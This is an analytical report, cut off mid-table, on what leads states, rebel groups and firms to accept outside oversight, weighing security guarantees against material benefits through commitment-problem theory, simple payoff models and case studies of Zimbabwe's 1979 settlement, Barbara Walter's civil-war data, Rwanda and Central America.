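# What makes actors accept shared oversight: security guarantees and material benefits

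## Why an actor may refuse oversight that would benefit it

Under shared oversight, an actor lets a body it does not control monitor, inspect or constrain it, usually alongside others who accept the same. States do this when they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons. Rebel armies do it when they gather their fighters in camps monitored by United Nations observers, and some AI companies do it when they let outside evaluators test their models. The actor often stands to gain because its rivals come under the same rules. It may still refuse, because the access it grants or the restraint it accepts leaves it open to harm if those rivals break the rules.

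Outsiders who want a reluctant actor to accept oversight can offer it a security guarantee. This is a third party's promise, backed by the means to act, to protect the actor from the harm that acceptance exposes it to. They can also offer a material benefit in return for acceptance, such as aid, technology, trade, money or market access. Or they can use coercive pressure, which means threatening the actor with a loss (sanctions, attack, harsher regulation) if it refuses. Most real deals mix these, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them led the actor to accept.

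Some research on civil war starts from an idea in the theory of war, that a peace deal can fail because no party can bind itself to it. Barbara Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) attributes failed peace talks to fighters' inability to enforce a treaty, or credibly commit to one, during the dangerous months of carrying it out. *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts* (2022) starts from the same idea but puts more weight on political, economic and legal rewards that outsiders tie to compliance. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's interview *How UN Peacekeeping Failures Shape Peace Processes with Anjali Dayal* (2021), the political scientist Anjali Dayal discusses a book in which she finds the idea insufficient for understanding the UN's part in negotiations.

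### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why governments go to war even though both sides lose something by fighting. Two governments that expect a certain result from a war would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. One reason they don't is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, so each misjudges what the other will accept. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that all sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself not to.

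He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a peace agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, because cheating now means losing the gains from future dealings. That doesn't work here, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

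Fearon distinguished the distrust in his model from ordinary suspicion. The parties understand each other's motives perfectly but distrust each other because of the situation they are in. This is a problem for oversight, which mainly provides information. An inspector can establish that a rival has broken its word, but unless someone acts on the finding, the rival goes unpunished and the party that kept its word bears the loss.

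Fearon's historical example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more. Both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed. The concession was small, but it was dangerous because it would change the next negotiation.

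Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in cases that Fearon had kept apart: a declining state that attacks a rising one, a state that strikes first because the first blow carries an advantage, and a quarrel over territory that is itself a source of strength. In each of them power can shift by a large amount in a short time. Suppose that two sides divide a flow of income worth V in total, 1 of it in each period, and that δ is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. The side that is strong today can secure M by fighting now. Its rival, once stronger, will be able to secure M′. The rival can hand over all of this period's income, but for the future it can credibly promise only what is left after its own M′, because it would take that much by force anyway. Fighting follows if

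M > 1 + δ(V − M′).

As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, so that V is 10, and war destroys a fifth of the income. An even chance of victory is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to the side that is strong today. If the rival's chance of winning will rise to 0.9, its M′ is 7.2, and the best offer it can credibly make is 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. This is less than 4, so the strong side attacks. If the rival's chance will rise only to 0.7, its best credible offer is 4.96 and peace holds. There is plenty to share in both cases, but in the first the strong side has no reason to believe the rival's promise of more than 3.52, even though the rival would willingly make it.

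Powell compared what is missing to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will choose an arbitrator over an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same either way, but only when the loser cannot ignore the award or go to court anyway.

Fearon and Powell were explaining war, and their argument applies to oversight only where accepting it shifts power, as it often does. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where the weak points are, and a rebel group that hands in its rifles cannot easily get them back. In discussing territory, Powell reports Fearon's result that a state can give up ground gradually without war if each piece changes the odds of victory only slightly. The difficulty arises when losing a single feature, such as a mountain pass or a river line, changes the odds sharply. By analogy, an actor could open itself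 to inspection in stages if each stage gave away little. Stages would not help with a secret that loses all its value the first time an outsider sees it.

Fearon and Powell also warned against relying too heavily on commitment problems as an explanation. Fearon did not find that European leaders in July 1914 thought the advantage of striking first made every settlement worthless. He thought it more plausible that such advantages aggravate other causes of war. Powell worried that "commitment problem" would become a label for any bargain that fails. An actor may also refuse oversight because it expects to win without it or because it intends to cheat.

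### A rule for accepting or refusing

A simple inequality helps to keep protection, payment and pressure apart. It is illustrative only, and its numbers measure no real case. An actor accepts oversight if

p(S + B) − (1 − p)L ≥ W.

Here p is the chance that the others keep their word, S the actor's gain from the arrangement if they do, B any added benefit, L the actor's loss if the others exploit it, and W the value of refusing. The reasoning is close to the sociologist James Coleman's model of trust, in which the decision to trust depends on the expected gain and loss, as summarised in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*.

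Suppose S is 10, L is 100 and W is 0. With no added benefit, the actor accepts only if p is at least 100/110, or about 0.91. It will therefore refuse an arrangement that works four times in five, even though it would be better off each time the arrangement worked. Outsiders can change its decision by adding a benefit, reducing the loss, or making refusal sufficiently worse for the actor.

| Chance that others keep their word | Benefit that suffices | Or: loss cut from 100 to | Or: penalty for refusing |
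|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 2.5 | 78 |

A material benefit works well when the actor is already fairly confident that others will comply. If the actor puts the probability of compliance, p, at 0.8, a payment of 15 is enough, which is not much more than the arrangement was worth to begin with. At p = 0.5 it takes 90, and at p = 0.2 the payment needed is impractically large. A security guarantee reduces the risk. A protector who can punish cheats raises p, and one who can shield or rescue the victim lowers L, the loss from being cheated. If a guarantee raises p from 0.5 to 0.91, no payment is needed. Pressure lowers W, the value of refusing, but does not reduce the danger. An actor that signs at p = 0.5 to escape a penalty of 45 still has an even chance of losing 100.

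The rule assumes that an actor cares about average outcomes and can offset one kind of loss with another kind of gain. For Fearon's gunslingers, L is death, and no sum of money makes up for that if only survivors receive it. In such cases, the benefit column of the table matters very little. The rule also treats p as a known number, but in practice the actor has to guess it, and a frightened government or board may guess low.

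### Payments at the start and payments over time

An actor accepts oversight once, but it has to keep complying whenever breaking the terms later looks attractive. The timing of a payment matters more than its size for sustaining that compliance.

Suppose an actor receives 10 in every period as long as it complies, and can now gain 40 from a single breach, after which the payments stop for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment due next period is worth 0.9 of its face value today, the one after that 0.81, and so on. The future payments are then worth 90 today (9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ...), so the actor complies. With a discount factor of 0.7, they are worth about 23, so it takes the 40. The break-even discount factor is 0.8. To keep an actor with a discount factor of 0.7 compliant, the payer would have to raise the payment to a little over 17 per period.

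If the payer hands over the whole 90 on the day of signature, the actor keeps it whether or not it complies, so the payment deters nothing. Paying early may still be a good way to win the signature. The acceptance rule assumes that B arrives only if the arrangement holds. If B arrives regardless, the sum needed drops from 15 to 12 at p = 0.8, and from 90 to 45 at p = 0.5. Early payment will therefore attract a payer who mainly wants a signature. To get ten years of compliance, the payer should hold most of the money back and offer it as a conditional incentive, a benefit that the payer spreads over time and stops if the recipient breaks the terms.

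Conditional payment also has a commitment problem, because the payer must remain willing to pay. Once a state has dismantled a programme, or an armed group has disbanded, the outsiders have most of what they wanted and the recipient has less to bargain with. By the logic of Powell's inequality, a recipient who foresees this will heavily discount the promised payments, or will ask for more of them at the start, when they secure the least compliance.

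The gain from a breach may also change. If it grows from 40 to 100, a stream of payments worth 90 is no longer enough to keep the actor from breaching, and the payer has to notice this before the actor does so.

### Aid and peacekeepers in one model

Addison and Murshed (2001), in *Credibility and Reputation in Peacemaking*, put payment and force into a single model of a peace agreement after a civil war. The government is tired of fighting. The rebels may gain by returning to war, provided that the government does not expect it. Their payoff is

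−½c₁w² + c₂θ(w − wᵉ),

where w is how hard they fight, wᵉ how hard the government expects them to fight, c₁ the cost of fighting, θ the loot within reach (diamonds or oil, say) and c₂ their appetite for it. The best choice for the rebels is w = c₂θ/c₁: more war where there is more to steal, less where fighting costs more.

If c₁ and c₂ are 1 and θ is 4, again only for illustration, rebels who promise peace, are believed and then attack gain 8. If both sides keep the peace, the rebels get 0. If the government sees the attack coming and prepares for it, the rebels fight anyway and get −8. They prefer honest peace to a war the government expects, but they would gain most by deceiving it, so the government is right not to believe their promise. Cheating also loses them their reputation, which in this model is worth exactly the 8 they gained. Because that loss comes later, they still come out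 ahead by cheating if they discount the future at all.

Outsiders can influence the rebels' choice in several ways. Arms controls raise c₁, while aid and limits on the trade in loot lower c₂. Peacekeepers or treaty terms can add a penalty for reneging, c₃, and the rebels' choice becomes w = (c₂θ − c₃)/c₁. With the numbers above, aid that halves c₂ cuts the fighting from 4 to 2. A penalty of 4 ends it, as does the same aid combined with a penalty of 2. In this model, an outsider short of either payment or force can make up for it with the other, up to a point.

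Addison and Murshed also described a case in which outsiders need neither. If the parties redistribute the loot so that it becomes part of everyone's assured income, θ falls to zero and nothing is left to seize. They thought this was more likely where wealth is spread across farmland, as in Mozambique, than where it comes from a few mines or wells, as in Angola.

Patience matters as much here as in the payment example. In a two-period game, even dishonest rebels hold back at first, to keep a good reputation that they can exploit later. This restraint weakens the less they care about the future, and Addison and Murshed argued that poverty makes people care less about it, followers more so than leaders. They also reported an opposing result from Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in whose model concern for the future makes parties fight harder, because destroying a rival now brings benefits in every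 later year. Addison and Murshed replied that rebels in a low-intensity war cannot hope to eliminate the government. That is a fair reply for the wars they had in mind, but it doesn't apply where one side might win outright and permanently. In that case, concern for the future could make an actor less willing to accept restraint.

The model assumes that aid lowers the appetite for loot and derives the rest from that, so it does not show whether aid works. *Enforcing Peace Agreements through Commitment Technologies* (Murshed and Verwimp, 2008) extended the model by adding grievance as a motive and by treating conditional aid and military enforcement as one package, which works only if the parties expect it to be effective. A package that the parties see as "cheap talk" leads to more fighting than no package. This result also follows from an assumption, that the cost of reneging turns negative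 when the expected value of the package is negative, and the equations do not explain why a weak force should be worse than none.

Murshed and Verwimp relied on the case of Rwanda, where President Habyarimana signed the Arusha peace agreement in 1993 under pressure from donors, the domestic opposition and the rebel army. His economy was failing, and donors were promising aid. In a speech to his own supporters, he called the agreement "just a scrap of paper". The small UN force had poor equipment and a weak mandate, and it could not prevent the violence once the agreement collapsed. At least 500,000 Tutsi died in the genocide. Murshed and Verwimp judged that neither the president nor the rebels were committed to peace. This limits what the case can prove about security guarantees, because even a stronger force would have faced parties looking for a way out of the agreement. The case does show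 that pressure and promised aid can get a leader to sign an agreement without getting him to comply with it.

Outside enforcement is often inadequate. One explanation is that the country paying for a force is frequently not the one sending the soldiers, as when European donors financed African Union troops in Darfur. A distant sponsor gains little from the peace and has to justify the cost to its taxpayers, so it funds too little enforcement. An actor weighing a guarantee therefore has to consider what the guarantor would lose if the promise failed.

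### Insurance, sanctions relief and liability shields

An offer can look like a material benefit but work as a security guarantee, or the reverse. This report counts a measure as a guarantee if it removes a loss that accepting oversight would create, and as a benefit if it adds a further gain.

Insurance pays out in money, but it can count as protection rather than a material benefit. If a firm fears that inspectors will leak its designs to a competitor, a policy that pays out after a leak reduces L. At p = 0.8, cover of 60 brings L down to 40 and the firm accepts. The insurer expects to pay one time in five, so the cover costs 12 on average. The benefit of 15 from the table is paid four times in five, so it also costs 12 on average. The two are equivalent for an actor that cares only about averages, so the choice between them matters only when there are other considerations. A firm that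 a leak would bankrupt wants the money when the leak happens. A state that fears invasion needs someone to prevent it, because compensation would do little to help, and a guarantor whose threat deters the invasion never has to act on it. Cheap cover for ordinary fires and accidents, offered to any firm that admits inspectors, is a material benefit because the firm already faced those risks before the inspectors came.

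Sanctions relief counts as a benefit because it removes a loss that acceptance did not create. If the same governments imposed the sanctions to force acceptance, relief also ends coercive pressure. An actor that loses 15 under sanctions, and escapes them only if the arrangement holds, faces the same choice whether the 15 is counted as a gain from accepting or a loss from refusing. Distinguishing the two descriptions therefore requires knowing who imposed the sanctions and why. Under either description, relief does not protect the actor from what a rival might do with the access it gains. A promise not to attack would come closer, but without a commitment to defend the actor it is only a security assurance, which is weaker than a guarantee.

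A liability shield can be either protection or payment. Inspection creates records, and a firm may fear that plaintiffs or prosecutors will use them. A rule that keeps those records out of court is protection, because it removes a risk that inspection created. A rule that caps damages for any accident, on condition that the firm accepts inspection, is payment, because it covers a risk the firm already carried. Lawyers call both rules safe harbours. When a single statute contains both, it is useful to know which clause the firms lobbied for.

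The effect of aid also depends on who receives it. In the acceptance rule, a benefit paid to the actor counts under B. If aid goes to its rival instead, and stops if the rival cheats, it raises p, because the rival has something to lose. In Addison and Murshed's model, aid to the rebels has this effect for the government. Conditional payments to one party can therefore protect another, so there may have been protection even in a case where outsiders paid everyone and defended no one.

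### Four questions to ask of any case

1. What did oversight expose the actor to? If the answer is paperwork and embarrassment, L is small and a modest payment may explain acceptance. If it is defeat or ruin, payment alone is a doubtful explanation.

2. What protection did anyone offer, and did the protector have the means and a reason of its own to act? A promise on paper counts for less than troops already in place.

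3. What did anyone pay, to whom, and when? Money at signature can explain why an actor signed but not why it was still complying five years later.

4. What happened when the protection or the payment was missing? An actor that had both and accepted does not show which one it needed. The useful evidence comes from similar actors who had only one, or from the same actor before an offer arrived and after someone withdrew it.

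## Zimbabwe 1979 and the case for security guarantees

In December 1979 the guerrillas fighting white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, agreed to gather in camps whose positions their enemy knew, with a few foreign soldiers in each to watch them. Barbara Walter treats the settlement as a leading example of an effective security guarantee. The guerrillas had good reason to refuse and held out for weeks. It is harder to tell what changed their minds, because Britain made them several offers at once while also pressuring them.

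### The settlement at Lancaster House

Rhodesia's white minority government had declared independence in 1965 without Britain's consent. By 1979 a guerrilla war had killed more than 20,000 people, according to The Herald (1979), a Rhodesian newspaper. White and black politicians inside the country had by then formed a government under Bishop Abel Muzorewa, but it lacked international recognition. It was fighting the Patriotic Front, an alliance of the guerrilla movements led by Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo. In September the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, brought the two sides to Lancaster House in London for talks. *The Lancaster House agreement forty years on* (2019), by British government historians, calls this a high-risk strategy because Britain stopped working with the United States and resumed sole responsibility for its colony.

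Muzorewa told the conference that he had come for recognition and the lifting of sanctions. Both were material benefits that Britain could largely deliver. The Front wanted majority rule, but it cared even more about who would control the army. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) quotes Mugabe as saying he would rather have the guerrillas control the army and Ian Smith's white party hold every seat in parliament than have a parliamentary majority while Smith controlled the army.

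The British plan, printed in *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), put a British Governor in charge until elections. The Rhodesian army would pull back to the area around its bases. The guerrillas would then have seven days to report to collection points and travel on to the assembly places. Until then, their best protection had been staying hidden. In the camps they would face a larger force, and their delegates feared encirclement.

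The Front also would not say how many fighters it had inside the country, so the British planned with their own estimates. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, explains such secrecy by noting that rebels who reveal their true strength may have to bring fighters out of hiding and expose arms depots and weak points. This conflict between proving compliance and staying safe from a rival is called the transparency-security trade-off.

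The Front accepted the ceasefire in principle on 5 December. The Herald attributed the breakthrough to a British assurance that no outside forces, including South African ones, would be in the country during the ceasefire. The negotiators had also put off the dispute over where each side's forces would go, and a Front spokesman said the Front still worried about its fighters' safety. On 11 December Carrington presented the details. The guerrillas would keep their weapons and stay under their own commanders, in places well away from Rhodesian bases. Some 1,200 men from Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Kenya and Fiji would monitor both armies, and would stay until independence if the parties wished. Four days later he added that the Governor would consider more sites if more fighters came in than the camps could hold. The parties signed on 21 December.

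White Rhodesians received a different kind of protection. White voters would elect 20 of the 100 members of the lower house, and for seven years only a unanimous vote of that house could change this. For ten years the same rule protected a declaration of rights, under which the state could take property only for listed purposes and with prompt, adequate compensation. Former owners could send this compensation abroad, and retired officials could send their pensions. Citizens could keep a second nationality, which Walter describes as an escape route for whites with British citizenship. By her account, whites also kept control of the air force. Most of these terms protected whites against losses that majority rule might bring, rather than paying them to accept it. All of them except the foreign passport depended on a future government honoring them.

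The Rhodesian Study Circle's *Bush War* reports that more than 25,000 fighters had entered the camps by 4 January 1980, but its page on the *Commonwealth Ceasefire Monitoring Force* gives the number as 22,000. Mugabe's party won the election, and the two armies did not go back to war.

### What Britain promised and what it did not

Walter writes that the Front signed only after Britain agreed to send the 1,200 troops and keep them there until a new government took over. She has good evidence that the troops mattered, though it dates from years afterwards. Mugabe, who made the decision to sign, told an interviewer that their presence in the assembly areas was the vital element because it kept the Rhodesian forces, with South African support, from attacking.

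Yet Carrington told the conference that no outside force could "guarantee" the ceasefire. The monitors would observe and report, and would carry weapons only for their own defence. They would not force either side to keep the peace or protect one army from the other. Hansard (1979), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a week later a minister, Ian Gilmour, assured MPs that the government did not intend to let the monitors be drawn into incidents. The monitoring force had very little of the power to act that a security guarantee requires.

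The force could make an attack on a camp politically damaging. Rhodesian troops who attacked one would probably have killed British soldiers, while serving under a British Governor whose government was about to decide on their country's independence. Walter calls this a military trip wire. But a trip wire deters only if the attacker expects a response, and Britain had not promised one. If breaches were sustained, the Governor was to act with "the forces which have accepted his authority". At the start of the ceasefire these were the Rhodesian forces, so he had better means of dealing with guerrillas who stayed in the bush than with Rhodesians who attacked a camp.

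Much of the Front's safety therefore came from other terms. Its fighters kept their rifles, and many of their camps were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so they could escape. The terms on South African troops are less certain. Walter writes that the troops could remain in the country but not interfere. Gilmour told MPs that there would be no South African units under the Governor, but he refused to remove individual South Africans from the Rhodesian forces. In the acceptance rule given earlier, the rifles and the nearby borders lowered L, the loss if the other side cheated, while the monitors raised p, the chance that it would keep its word.

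Pressure and money also played a part. Paul Hubbard's *The Lancaster House Conference, 1979* describes how Carrington had settled the constitution separately with Muzorewa's delegation and kept meeting it while the Front held out over land. The Governor was already in Salisbury, the capital, before the Front accepted the final terms. A party that walked out therefore risked Britain holding an election without it. Sonny Ramphal, then Commonwealth Secretary-General, later recalled that an American assurance of money for buying land helped to bring the Front back on that issue. The negotiations show that the Front would not assemble its fighters without military assurances, but not that those assurances would have been enough on their own.

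### Why disarmament calls for an outsider

Walter's general argument starts from a difference between civil wars and wars between states. Two states that make peace keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other can fight from behind its own border and is not much worse off than before. Enemies in a civil war have to live in one country with one army, so each side must at some point disband its forces or merge them with the enemy's. After that, it can neither punish a breach nor survive an attack. This is the most severe form of the commitment problem, and it may keep enemies fighting even when they agree on land, voting and the constitution.

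Walter argued that disarming slowly and in turns only delays the problem, because there is still a point after which a side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy can simply wait for it. She added that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk may still be too dangerous for the people who must carry it out. Under the acceptance rule, an actor that gets no added benefit and loses nothing by refusing will reject such a plan if it stands to lose more than 19 times what it stands to gain. That ratio is plausible for fighters who fear a massacre. New joint institutions offer little reassurance either, since they are untested and run by recent enemies.

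An outsider can break the deadlock by ensuring that cheating leaves a side worse off, but only if the outsider's promise to do so is believable. Walter set three conditions. The guarantor needs an interest in keeping the promise, such as colonial ties, investments or an alliance. It must be willing to use force and have enough of it to punish whichever side cheats. It should also show its resolve by accepting some risk or loss, for example by putting troops where an attack would hit them. In 1979 Britain met the first condition and partly met the third. It had enough force to meet the second but said it was not willing to use it.

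She did not require the protector to be neutral. Britain's supposed bias towards the white Rhodesians seems to have made them more confident of surviving under majority rule, which suggests that a frightened minority may accept a protector partly because it favours them.

### Forty-one civil wars

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a war as settled if the parties negotiated a treaty, the opposition survived as an organised party, and the peace lasted at least five years. She defined a guarantee as any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty. She called it weak if a leader had only made a public promise, moderate if at least 500 soldiers were in place beforehand, and strong if there were at least 10,000.

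All 6 wars with a guarantee ended in a settlement, against 2 of the 35 without one. That comparison overstates the effect of a guarantee, because in 24 of the 35 the parties never held serious talks, so there was no treaty to guarantee. Among the 17 wars in her list that had negotiations, all 6 with a guarantee ended in a settlement, against 2 of the 11 without one.

| Wars compared | Success with a guarantee | Success without |
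|---|---|---|
| All civil wars | 6 of 6 | 2 of 35 |
| Wars with negotiations | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
| Wars in which the parties reached a settlement | 6 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

The gap is still wide. When Walter ran the narrower comparison, the correlation between guarantees and settlement fell only from 0.84 to 0.78, and the counts in the table reproduce both figures. Most rival explanations did worse. Across all 41 wars, long and bloody ones were more likely to end in a settlement, but among the 17 negotiated wars, neither length nor death toll made a difference. She concluded that suffering gets enemies to negotiate but not to agree. A military stalemate did help once talks had begun, but mediators did not, and ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others.

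The last row of the table uses Walter's 1999 article, in which she separated reaching a settlement from carrying it out. Of the 11 negotiations without a guarantee, 7 produced a settlement, and 5 of those settlements collapsed, in Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda. In 1997 she had also listed Vietnam and Jordan among the failed treaties, but she left them out of the later article because it does not count agreements that cover only matters such as a ceasefire or the departure of foreign troops. Armed groups therefore quite often accept terms that nobody has guaranteed. Guarantees are more closely associated with whether groups keep to the terms than with whether they accept them, although Walter's theory allows for both a refusal to sign and a later collapse.

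Walter compared guarantees with the costs of war, the divisibility of the stakes, mediation and identity, but had no measure of aid, trade or sanctions relief. In her theory, side-payments are among the tools that states use with each other but that enemies in a civil war lack. Her results can therefore show that guarantees predict settlement better than mediation does, but not that they work better than payment.

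### Colombia and Yemen, where money was enough

The two wars that settled without a guarantee are the closest her data comes to a test of material benefits. In Colombia, Conservatives and Liberals ended a ten-year war in 1958. The national army had mostly kept out of it, and small bands of armed peasants did the fighting. In Yemen, royalists and republicans reached an unwritten agreement in 1970. The royalists had no regular army and had to negotiate with tribal leaders for men before every large operation.

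Walter explains both cases by the absence of organised partisan forces. The parties in Colombia bought the loyalty of powerful generals, and the parties in Yemen bought the loyalty of the tribes, so they got fairly neutral troops without disarming anyone. Neither side could launch a surprise attack, and neither was left defenceless for a time. The Colombian parties also split political posts equally and alternated the presidency, so each knew in advance how much power it would have.

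If she is right, payment worked where settlement did not expose the parties to destruction, as the acceptance rule would predict. But she arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and she did not report whether any of the nine failed negotiations also involved fighters whose loyalty could be bought. If some did, her explanation would be weaker. Laos and Chad would be good cases to check.

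### Fewer troops where enemies share power

Walter found that among the six guaranteed settlements, those with weak guarantees also had extensive power-sharing, meaning terms that give each former enemy a fixed share of offices, territory, revenue or military command. Sudan's 1972 settlement had the weakest guarantee, a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, that returning southern rebels would be safe. But it also gave the south its own regional government, with tax revenue to support it, and required half the officers and soldiers in the army's southern command to be southerners.

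In Lebanon, by contrast, the 1958 settlement provided for little more than a four-member cabinet divided between the two camps, and about 14,000 American troops backed it. The 1976 agreement dealt only with military matters, and some 30,000 Syrian troops enforced it. Zimbabwe came in between, with reserved seats for whites and 1,200 monitors. An actor that keeps some power of its own seems to need less outside protection.

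Walter did not think power-sharing could fully replace an outside guarantor. During Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibo secessionists an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mainly Ibo police in their own areas. Without a guarantor, the offer did little to reduce their fear, and the war ended in a government victory. A large outside force may also be the cause of a thin treaty rather than a response to it, because a power that lands 14,000 soldiers can stop a war before the parties have worked out much of an agreement.

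Walter recognised that outside troops eventually leave, and argued that they get the parties through the transition while lasting peace depends on the political terms. The British Governor and the monitors left Zimbabwe at independence in 1980. From 1983, the country's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where Nkomo, the leader of the weaker guerrilla movement, had most of his support. The reserved seats had protected whites, but no comparable term protected Nkomo's supporters.

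### How much six cases can prove

If settlements had fallen at random among the 17 negotiated wars, all six wars with guarantees would have settled only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so luck alone is a poor explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain, because even guarantees that worked only 61 per cent of the time would produce six successes in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Walter also tried a regression that weighs several causes together, but the effect of guarantees was hard to estimate because none in her data had failed.

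The result also depends on how Walter classified a handful of wars. She counts Zimbabwe as having a moderate guarantee because more than 500 soldiers were there, although Carrington denied that they could guarantee anything. A stricter reader might also reject the guarantee in Sudan, which relied on an emperor's word, and perhaps the one in Nicaragua in 1989, which consisted of 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers.

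Walter treats Chad as a war without a guarantee, although its agreement of August 1979 called for a force from Guinea, Benin and Congo to enforce the ceasefire. The force did not arrive on time and the government collapsed. But if a public promise without troops counts as a guarantee in Sudan, where peace held, the promise in Chad could reasonably count too. Lebanon's 1976 settlement is another doubtful success, since historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

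| Coding | Settled with a guarantee | Settled without | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's own | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 | 0.2% |
| Zimbabwe had no guarantee | 5 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 0.9% |
| Chad had a guarantee, which failed | 6 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 1.3% |
| Lebanon's 1976 settlement failed | 5 of 6 | 2 of 11 | 1.8% |
| Zimbabwe, Sudan and Nicaragua had no guarantee | 3 of 3 | 5 of 14 | 8% |
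| All of these changes | 2 of 4 | 5 of 13 | 56% |

The finding holds if any one of the changes is right but disappears if all of them are, a harsh reading that few people would accept in full. With so few cases, the result depends more on the judgement about what counts as a guarantee than on the statistics.

Guarantors may also choose wars that were going to end anyway. Walter anticipated this objection, and one of her two replies was the comparison limited to wars in which the two sides negotiated. This removes the hopeless cases, but a cautious government can still pick the most promising of the rest. Her data give some reason to suspect that this happened, because the strongest guarantees went to the less bloody wars.

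Walter's other reply is better. If guarantees had no effect on whether peace came, the parties should have signed as soon as they settled their political quarrels. Instead they argued at length about outside protection, usually as the last issue, as at Lancaster House. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share power and form a joint army, and asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the terms. Walter thinks the peace failed for lack of a guarantee, but Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected it to fail. The case is good evidence that the fighters wanted protection, but weaker evidence that protection would have saved the agreement.

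### Rwanda and the later studies

Walter's 2002 book extended the data to wars that began by 1992 and compared the success in Zimbabwe with the failure in Rwanda. In 1997 she had written that negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the treaty. In the book she wrote that they "almost always" did, and that the third party could verify the transition instead of enforcing the treaty. Power-sharing, which in 1997 she had thought mainly helped a peace to last, became a second condition for the parties to carry out a treaty. These changes bring the theory closer to what Britain supplied in 1979, but they also make it less distinctive, since observers who only verify do not protect anyone directly.

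Rwanda's Arusha agreement of 1993 was generous on power-sharing, promising the mainly Tutsi rebels 40 per cent of the soldiers and half the officers in a joint army. A UN force of about 2,500 was in the country when the genocide began in April 1994. It was twice the size of the force Britain had organised for Rhodesia, and by the 1997 threshold of 500 soldiers it would have counted as a moderate guarantee. In the first days Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. An attack on a trip-wire force is meant to bring a stronger response, but Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council then voted to reduce the force to about 270.

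The number of soldiers is therefore a poor measure of a guarantee unless the governments that sent them are prepared to keep them there after taking losses. Britain's legal position in Rhodesia may also have mattered, because Rhodesian commanders had accepted a British Governor's authority, whereas nobody outside Rwanda had such authority over its army. Power-sharing may even have made matters worse in Rwanda, because every post promised to the rebels was a loss to some Hutu officer or politician. Walter could answer that guarantees help only parties who want to stop fighting, and Murshed and Verwimp doubted that either side in Rwanda did. That is a fair limit on the theory, but the parties' willingness has to be judged before the outcome is known, because otherwise any failed guarantee can be blamed on a lack of will.

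Later researchers looked at more settlements and gave more weight to their terms. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing, and found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more of these. They argued that such terms ease each side's fear that its rival will take over the state and use it against them, which is much the same fear that Walter wanted outsiders to relieve.

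Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun combined the two approaches in *Fostering Peace after Civil War* (2009), using agreements from 1945 to 2005. They distinguished fear-reducing terms, such as shares in government, from cost-increasing terms, such as outside guarantees, which make a return to war less worthwhile. Agreements with more terms of either kind were less likely to break down. In the acceptance rule, fear-reducing terms mostly reduce L and cost-increasing terms mostly raise p, so there is no reason to expect only one kind to work.

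Both studies start from existing agreements, so they are better evidence about compliance than about acceptance. They also have a version of Walter's selection problem. Enemies who already expect peace to last may find it easier to agree on joint command of an army, and the peace may last as much because of that expectation as because of the terms.

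## Central America in the 1990s and the case against forceful guarantees

El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992 with no outside army ready to defend either side, and Guatemala's ended the same way in 1996. On Walter's original theory, the guerrillas should have refused to disarm or soon gone back to war. In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Peceny and Stanley (2001) compared these two wars with Nicaragua's and argued that outsiders need not always offer a forceful guarantee. They argued that outsiders who promote liberal democracy can change both a country's institutions and how the combatants see themselves, so that former enemies come to accept democratic rules. In Walter's theory, by contrast, the combatants' aims stay the same.

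Peceny and Stanley read Walter as saying that a guarantee is necessary for a settlement but not sufficient. One lasting settlement without a guarantee is enough to refute the claim that guarantees are necessary, and they offered two. But those settlements alone do not show that democratic reform ended the wars.

### Three settlements compared

The wars had similar causes. Burgerman (2006), in *Making Peace Perform in War-Transition Countries*, points to extreme inequality, the lack of any peaceful route to political change, and security forces that repressed the opposition. In El Salvador and Guatemala, left-wing guerrillas fought military-dominated governments that the United States supported. In Nicaragua, the left-wing Sandinista guerrillas had already taken power, and the United States financed the Contra rebels against them. The death and homicide figures below are Burgerman's.

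| | Nicaragua, 1990 | El Salvador, 1992 | Guatemala, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War deaths | 80,000 to 110,000 | about 75,000 | about 200,000 |
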